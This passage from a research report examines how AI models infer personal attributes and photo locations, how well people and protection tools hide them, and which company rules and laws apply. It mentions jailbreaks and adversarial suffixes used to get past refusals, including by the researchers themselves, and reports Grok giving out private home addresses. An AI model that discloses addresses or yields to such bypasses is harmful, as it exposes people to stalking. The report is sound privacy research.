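The researchers then told participants which attribute a model could infer and asked them to rewrite the comment to prevent the inference. Only 27.6% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded on 50.0% of the comments after a single simple instruction. Rescriber, a tool designed to remove explicit personal details, succeeded at best on 24.0% of the comments in which it found something to remove.

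One comment described a ghost said to haunt a former royal palace in Munich. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" but kept the references to the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model still inferred Munich. A participant instead wrote about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man and left out the ornate decoration, which prevented the model from inferring Munich. In this case, the participant had noticed that several details pointed to the same place.

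In a sample of 124 rewrites, about 60% involved paraphrasing, which succeeded only 37% of the time. Making a detail more general succeeded 67% of the time and deleting it 63%. These rates are useful for comparing strategies, but they overstate how often rewrites succeed in general because the researchers deliberately chose similar numbers of effective and ineffective ones. Staab and colleagues also found that a program built for paraphrasing barely improved privacy. Paraphrasing therefore seems to be a poor way to hide clues to personal attributes, although it would probably destroy a protective suffix effectively.

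The survey may overestimate how well people would protect themselves in everyday life, where nobody tells them which attribute is at risk. It may also underestimate this, because participants worked on comments that weren't their own. They had less reason to try hard, and they knew less about the supposed author than about themselves, which could have made the clues harder to spot.

### Altering photos to hide where they were taken

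A photo can be changed slightly all over, which gives protective methods more room than text does. *GeoShield* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) changes the pixels by amounts meant to be too small to notice. GPT-4o first describes the photo without giving any hint of its location, and the program compares this description with how several open image models represent the photo. It treats whatever the description leaves out as geographical information, then adjusts the pixels to weaken that part of the representation, focusing on revealing objects such as a distinctive tower.

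With the protection applied, GPT-4o placed 1.1% of 1,602 Street View images within 1 km of their true locations, down from 7.3%, and 17.5% within 750 km, down from 73.4%. The protection had less effect on Gemini 2.5, which still placed 59.1% within 750 km, down from 79.2%. It also still worked after blurring and the kind of compression that social media sites apply.

The changes affected more than location. LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, described the photos before and after the changes, and the two descriptions scored 0.39 on a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. A milder method scored 0.62 but gave very little protection.

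*Hiding in Plain Sight* proposes a less direct way to change the photo. The method passes it through a diffusion model, an image generator that builds pictures by gradually removing noise, and steers the result towards a false location. The researchers compared their method with GeoShield on newer models, using some of Luo and colleagues' California photos that showed people in private surroundings. They used jailbreaks on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 because these models refuse many requests to locate photos. The table gives the percentage of photos that each model located.

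| Model | Within 1 km, original | Within 1 km, GeoShield | Within 1 km, diffusion | Within 750 km, original | Within 750 km, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.1 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 90.6 | 95.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4 | 17.1 | 2.3 | 82.7 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2 | 14.9 | 3.0 | 100 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 6.9 | 2.1 | 0 | 97.4 | 94.6 |

The diffusion method hid the neighbourhood well and partly hid the city, but it did not hide the country. GPT-5 placed 59% of the original photos within 25 km of their true location, and 33% of the altered ones. GPT-5 and Claude placed more of the altered photos than the originals within 750 km because they answered more often when the photos were altered.

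GeoShield did much worse here than in its developers' own tests, and newer models can't fully explain this. Both papers tested GPT-4.1 on Street View images from the same collection, and in both it placed about 78% of the originals within 750 km. GeoShield reduced this to 20.9% in Liu and colleagues' tests, but only to 59.6% in the later ones. The later tests used only about 100 images, but chance can't explain so large a gap. The later researchers were also testing a competitor to their own method, and Liu and colleagues had resized their images to 640 pixels square, so differences in set-up may have mattered.

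Three expert raters gave the diffusion method's photos more than 4.85 out of 5 for looking natural and resembling the originals, and found more visible flaws in the photos altered by the other methods. Three raters is a very small sample, but GPT-5 also described the diffusion method's photos almost as well as the originals. The method's main drawback is that it is slow, taking about two minutes per photo on a powerful graphics card, compared with 38 seconds for GeoShield.

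An attacker can try to remove the protection from a photo, just as they can delete a suffix. The researchers tested this on photos that were especially easy to locate, using a program that removes small adversarial changes. Cleaning the protected photos reduced GPT-5's average error from 194 km to 50 km and Claude's from 135 km to 43 km. Claude then placed 13% of them within 1 km, compared with 20% of unprotected photos that had gone through the same program. The protection still had some effect after cleaning, but someone trying to find a particular house would have recovered much of the location information it was meant to hide.

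To hide the country as well, the researchers tried repainting houses, trees and other plants in the photo. When the five models answered, they still named the right country for between 50% and 85% of these pictures. The edited photo also shows buildings and trees that were never there, which many people would consider too great a change to a picture of their own garden that they want to share.

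## Reports from deployed services, provider rules and the law

People can only partly protect their own posts and photos, so it matters how often strangers use chatbots to profile them, but nobody has good figures. The public record is mostly AI companies' descriptions of accounts they have banned, plus a few press tests and court cases. In the best-documented cases, nobody reported that a user had bypassed a refusal, let alone used an adversarial suffix to do it.

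### Known cases

The largest cases are government operations. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes surveillance that Anthropic traced to people linked to governments in Mali, China and Iran. In Mali, a consultant to the security authorities used Claude to create a system that collects data from mobile phone operators and builds dossiers on people. In China, gathering intelligence on religious affairs once required many teams of analysts, but a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month. Chinese officials also used Claude to judge how politically sensitive social media posts were and to pick possible targets for questioning or closer monitoring.

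That last use comes close to attribute inference, because it turned a judgment about posts into a judgment about the people who wrote them. The Axios account mentions no suffix or jailbreak. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. His point about cost is consistent with Staab and colleagues' finding that profiling is cheap.

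OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes smaller attempts by people apparently linked to the Chinese government. One user asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised that government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. The models returned only public information, which didn't include the funders or the organisers. OpenAI describes no bypass and doesn't say whether the models withheld the answers or couldn't find them. A bypass would have helped only if the models had withheld them.

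An August 2025 report by Anthropic lists a case in which a criminal used Claude to profile victims from data stolen with malware.

Cases involving private individuals rarely become public. 凤凰网 reported one in *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese news story based on reporting by USA Today. OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old Florida man who had described to ChatGPT how he planned to kill his former girlfriend. He had also written about her interests and the places she often went, so he didn't need a model to infer them. The story doesn't mention any bypass of the model's refusals. An officer who read the chat records said they didn't include ChatGPT's replies, so they can't show whether the model helped him.

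In December 2025, Dupré, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, described a test of xAI's chatbot Grok with the names of 33 people who weren't public figures. Grok immediately gave the correct current home address for 10 of them and an outdated one for seven. It refused outright only once. A dozen times, it gave details of other people, often with similar names, which could lead a stalker to the wrong person's home. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable requests.

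The test used no jailbreak because there was almost nothing to bypass. It also involved looking up facts rather than inferring them, and at least some of the addresses came from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. The OECD's AI incident monitor entry *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) classifies the disclosures as actual harm, not just a risk.

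Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", and all four refused. This is weak evidence of restraint, because he didn't name anyone, so no model could have answered. But when he asked where else he could find an address, Gemini named several websites that sell such information. ChatGPT at first described only types of source, then listed ten companies when he asked for them. Sherman didn't try a jailbreak, but he suggests that others should try one. His polite second question worked much like the series of questions that got photo locations from o3.

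*AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts that could help stalkers spy on victims* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports on manipulation too, but it concerns help with spying on people, which is different from inferring facts about them. "Manipulative prompts" also sounds more like hand-written persuasion than a string of gibberish.

In 2023, Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sites for *"Do Anything Now"*, a study named after a popular role-play. People had written these prompts in ordinary language and shared them. Such a collection shows which methods people share, but not how often anyone uses them to profile a private person.

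### Why the records miss so much

Companies can report only what they detect, and they publish only some of that. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. OpenAI calls its account of Chinese users a limited snapshot.

Large operations are also easier to detect, because an office that produces thousands of dossiers a month leaves a pattern that a stalker's single question doesn't. Suppose 20 organisations and 20,000 individuals use a chatbot to profile people without their consent, and the company detects half of the organisations but only one individual in 1,000. It would find 10 organisations and 20 individuals. If it then published the most striking cases, readers would see mainly government projects, although individuals outnumbered organisations by 1,000 to one. These numbers are made up, but the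 difference in detection is plausible.

A company also can't see what people do with other models, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with a provider. Klein told Axios that some users had switched to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or bans got in their way, and the Malian government ended up running its system locally on other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that one operation may use several AI models at different stages.

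The records are a little more informative about suffixes, because gibberish stands out more than an ordinary question. If many people were adding suffixes to requests about strangers, companies would probably have noticed and mentioned some of them. But published case studies often describe what a user wanted without giving the exact prompts, so the lack of such reports is only weak evidence that suffixes are rare.

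### What the companies forbid

The three largest American providers have rules on these uses. The table summarises Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which have been in force since 20 November.

| Company | Profiling and tracking | Inferring traits | Getting round safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No profiling or monitoring that compromises others' privacy | No classifying people by behaviour, traits or biometric data, including inferring sensitive attributes | Banned |
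| Anthropic | No tracking without consent; no unmasking, locating or compiling dossiers on people in order to harm them | No inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Banned without prior authorisation |
| Google | No tracking or monitoring without consent | No specific rule, but users must respect privacy rights | Banned |

None of these rules clearly forbids asking where the hook-turn commuter lives. Anthropic's rule on locating people depends on the user's purpose, which isn't clear from the question. OpenAI's rule depends on whether a home city is a "sensitive attribute", a term its policy doesn't define. Google bans tracking, but a single guess about a city may not count as tracking.

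Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy*, a help page from 2025, sets a broader rule for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. It tells users not to have agents build profiles based on people's sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances, even when the user intends no harm. However, the page predates the current policy and may no longer apply.

These rules all apply to users. They let a company close someone's account, but they don't make its model more likely to refuse. Dupré points out that xAI's terms prohibited violating a person's privacy while its model, Grok, was giving out home addresses. Users may not know about such rules, because terms of service tend to use language too complex for people to understand fully, according to *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026).

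Trained behaviour also differs from the rules in the other direction. Anthropic notes that a user who runs into one of its real-time blocks hasn't necessarily broken the policy. Separate company documents describe how a model should behave. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, models should not provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among many values that Claude should weigh against each other. These documents are closer than the usage policies to what a suffix attacks, but they only set a goal for training, which a model may not meet. Even if a suffix removes a trained refusal, the ban on profiling still applies to the user.

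### How the law treats inferred facts

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This can include information the person never disclosed. In the 2017 *Nowak* case, the EU Court of Justice held that the definition can include opinions and assessments about someone. If the commuter is identifiable, "lives in Melbourne" is personal data, and the wrong guess "lives in Sydney" probably is too.

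An anonymous commuter is identifiable in law if someone is reasonably likely to use the available means of identifying them, which depends partly on what those means cost. Lermen and colleagues showed that language models can match accounts cheaply, which could bring more anonymous accounts under the law.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data to exclude information held by an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person, even if someone else can. Whether the law covers a comment would then depend more on who holds it. The European Parliament and member states can change the proposal before adopting it, so anyone relying on the definition will need to check the version in force.

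The GDPR has stricter rules for some facts about a person, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some officials and heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests. The authorities published parts of the declarations online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. The name isn't itself sensitive, but a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. The court held that the stricter rules also apply to publishing information that could indirectly reveal a sensitive fact.

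This ruling is relevant to attribute inference because it covers facts that a reader has to deduce. It also raises the question of how reliable the deduction must be. A name is strong evidence of a partner's sex, but a capable model could find weak evidence of someone's politics or health in almost any long posting history. If weak evidence counts, nearly all personal writing becomes sensitive data. In a 2024 case about medicines sold online, the court held that an order could reveal health data even when it was only probable that the medicine was for the customer, but it set no numerical threshold. A leaked draft of the 2025 proposal would have limited the stricter rules to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, but the Commission dropped that change before publication.

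The GDPR's list of sensitive facts also leaves out many that matter to a stalker. Age, income and home city count as ordinary personal data, even if revealing them could cause harm.

California's privacy law explicitly defines personal information to include inferences that a business uses to create a profile of a consumer's characteristics, preferences or behaviour. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers who request their data are entitled to see these inferences, even if the business made them itself from public information. An amendment in force since January 2025 makes clear that personal information can exist in an AI system that can output it.

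The Californian law covers businesses above certain thresholds, not a private person using a chatbot. It gives extra protection to data that locates someone to within 564 metres, the limit that Luo and colleagues used, but only if the data is "derived from a device". That wording clearly covers a phone's GPS signal, but it is less clear whether it covers a street that a model worked out from the houses in a photo.

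The EU's AI Act deals with a narrower problem. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that use biometric data, such as facial features, to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has limited exceptions, including some for law enforcement. It doesn't cover guesses based on a forum comment or a picture of someone's kitchen, because neither is biometric data, or guesses about age or income, even from a face. In November 2025, the Commission also proposed amending this law, mainly to delay its rules for high-risk systems. The proposal left the biometric ban unchanged, but here too the adopted text could differ.

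Another part of the Act, the ban on social scoring, does mention inference. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* tells customers that the ban includes scores based on inferred or predicted characteristics. But the ban applies only when the score leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment, and it doesn't cover a stalker looking for an address, because the stalker isn't scoring anyone.

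### Who is responsible after a bypass

Suppose a chatbot refuses to say where a photo of a house was taken, but a stalker gets around the refusal and uses the answer to find the house. The company can close his account for breaking its rules, but that doesn't help the person who lives there, who has no contract with the company and may never learn how the stalker found them.

Criminal law is more useful because it concerns what the stalker did, whatever tool he used. The prosecutors in the Florida case didn't need to show that the man had bypassed any safeguards. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation under an agreement that avoided prison.

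The GDPR might not apply to the stalker, because it exempts purely personal or household activity. He might try to claim that exemption if he kept the inferred address to himself. The exemption would be much harder to claim if he published the address to everyone online, because the Court of Justice held in 2003 that such publication is not a household activity.

The company's position is less settled. Under the GDPR, the main duties fall on whoever decides why and how to process personal data. In this example, the stalker chose the purpose and the company built most of the means. The company could argue that it tried to prevent this use. But a task force of EU data protection authorities said in its 2024 report on ChatGPT that a company can't use its terms and conditions to pass its own GDPR duties on to users. That view was preliminary and concerned what users type into the chatbot rather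 than jailbreaks, but it suggests that a ban on jailbreaking wouldn't be a complete defence.

A company also has to take security measures that suit the risk, the cost and the state of the art, so a successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily mean the company broke the law. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, a court that demanded an unbreakable refusal would be demanding something nobody has built. A more reasonable test would be whether the company had dealt with simple and well-known methods. Under that test, a court could more easily excuse a company for not anticipating a new suffix than for failing to handle a second question.

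The EU's new Product Liability Directive may help some victims. It covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer whose defective product contributed to the damage can't reduce its liability on the grounds that a third party, such as a stalker, also contributed. The victim would still have to show that the model was defective. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, but not a loss of privacy by itself.

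In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from most liability for content that others provide. Courts have not settled whether it also covers text generated by a company's own model. A company might argue that its model only repeated information from elsewhere, as Grok apparently did with data brokers' records. That argument is weaker for an inference, since the conclusion may not have been published anywhere else.

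Liability rules should treat a company that never trained its model to refuse requests for addresses at least as severely as one whose model's refusals were bypassed. If companies were liable only for failed refusals, a company could reduce its risk by not training its model to refuse, and people could then get addresses without a jailbreak.

### The case for restricting inference

Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, argues that privacy law relies too heavily on people controlling individual records. People can't sensibly consent to an inference they don't foresee, and they can't ask a company to delete a model's ability to make it. He draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy depends on the context in which people share information. The hook-turn commuter was complaining about traffic to other forum users and wouldn't have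 expected the post to reveal their city to every reader.

Part of this argument is well supported. In the survey by Wang, Feamster and colleagues, people were only slightly able to tell what a model would infer from a comment. A warning to be careful about what they post is of little use if they can't see which words reveal their personal attributes. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* adds that members of the public, as well as experts, can use vision-language models in ways that cause harm.

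Ogbogu wants US law to cover inferred information, as California's already does to some extent. He also wants companies to audit what their models can infer and to publish assessments of the effects. The audits seem less promising as a way to restrict inference, because they would probably find that every strong model can infer personal attributes. It would be more useful to measure what a deployed service discloses, to whom, and how persistently users have to ask.

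Many people also have good reasons to ask a model for an inference. Journalists work out where photos were taken to check claims about wars and disasters. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) describes how Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, tested 20 models on 25 travel photos. A few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens, an image search tool, and the rest did worse. The journalists would have lost little if those models had refused, though newer models are more capable. Anthropic's surveillance rules exempt journalism that doesn't serve a prohibited purpose, and the GDPR requires EU countries to make exemptions for journalism.

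Researchers need similar freedom, because nobody can measure these risks without asking models to profile people. Google may allow exceptions for scientific work or where the public benefit is large enough. But OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires prior authorisation for jailbreaking. A researcher testing whether a suffix removes a commercial model's refusals to infer personal attributes would therefore need the company's permission or have to break its rules, even if the research was meant to check the company's own claims.

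Searching for missing people is the hardest case because they usually can't consent to a search, and some adults who disappear are hiding from a violent partner. That partner could send a chatbot the same photo and plea for help as a worried relative. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) expressly allowed police to analyse data to locate missing people. The current policy omits this permission and bans tracking people without their consent, though Anthropic can agree different terms with government customers. OpenAI requires police to get its approval for any use.
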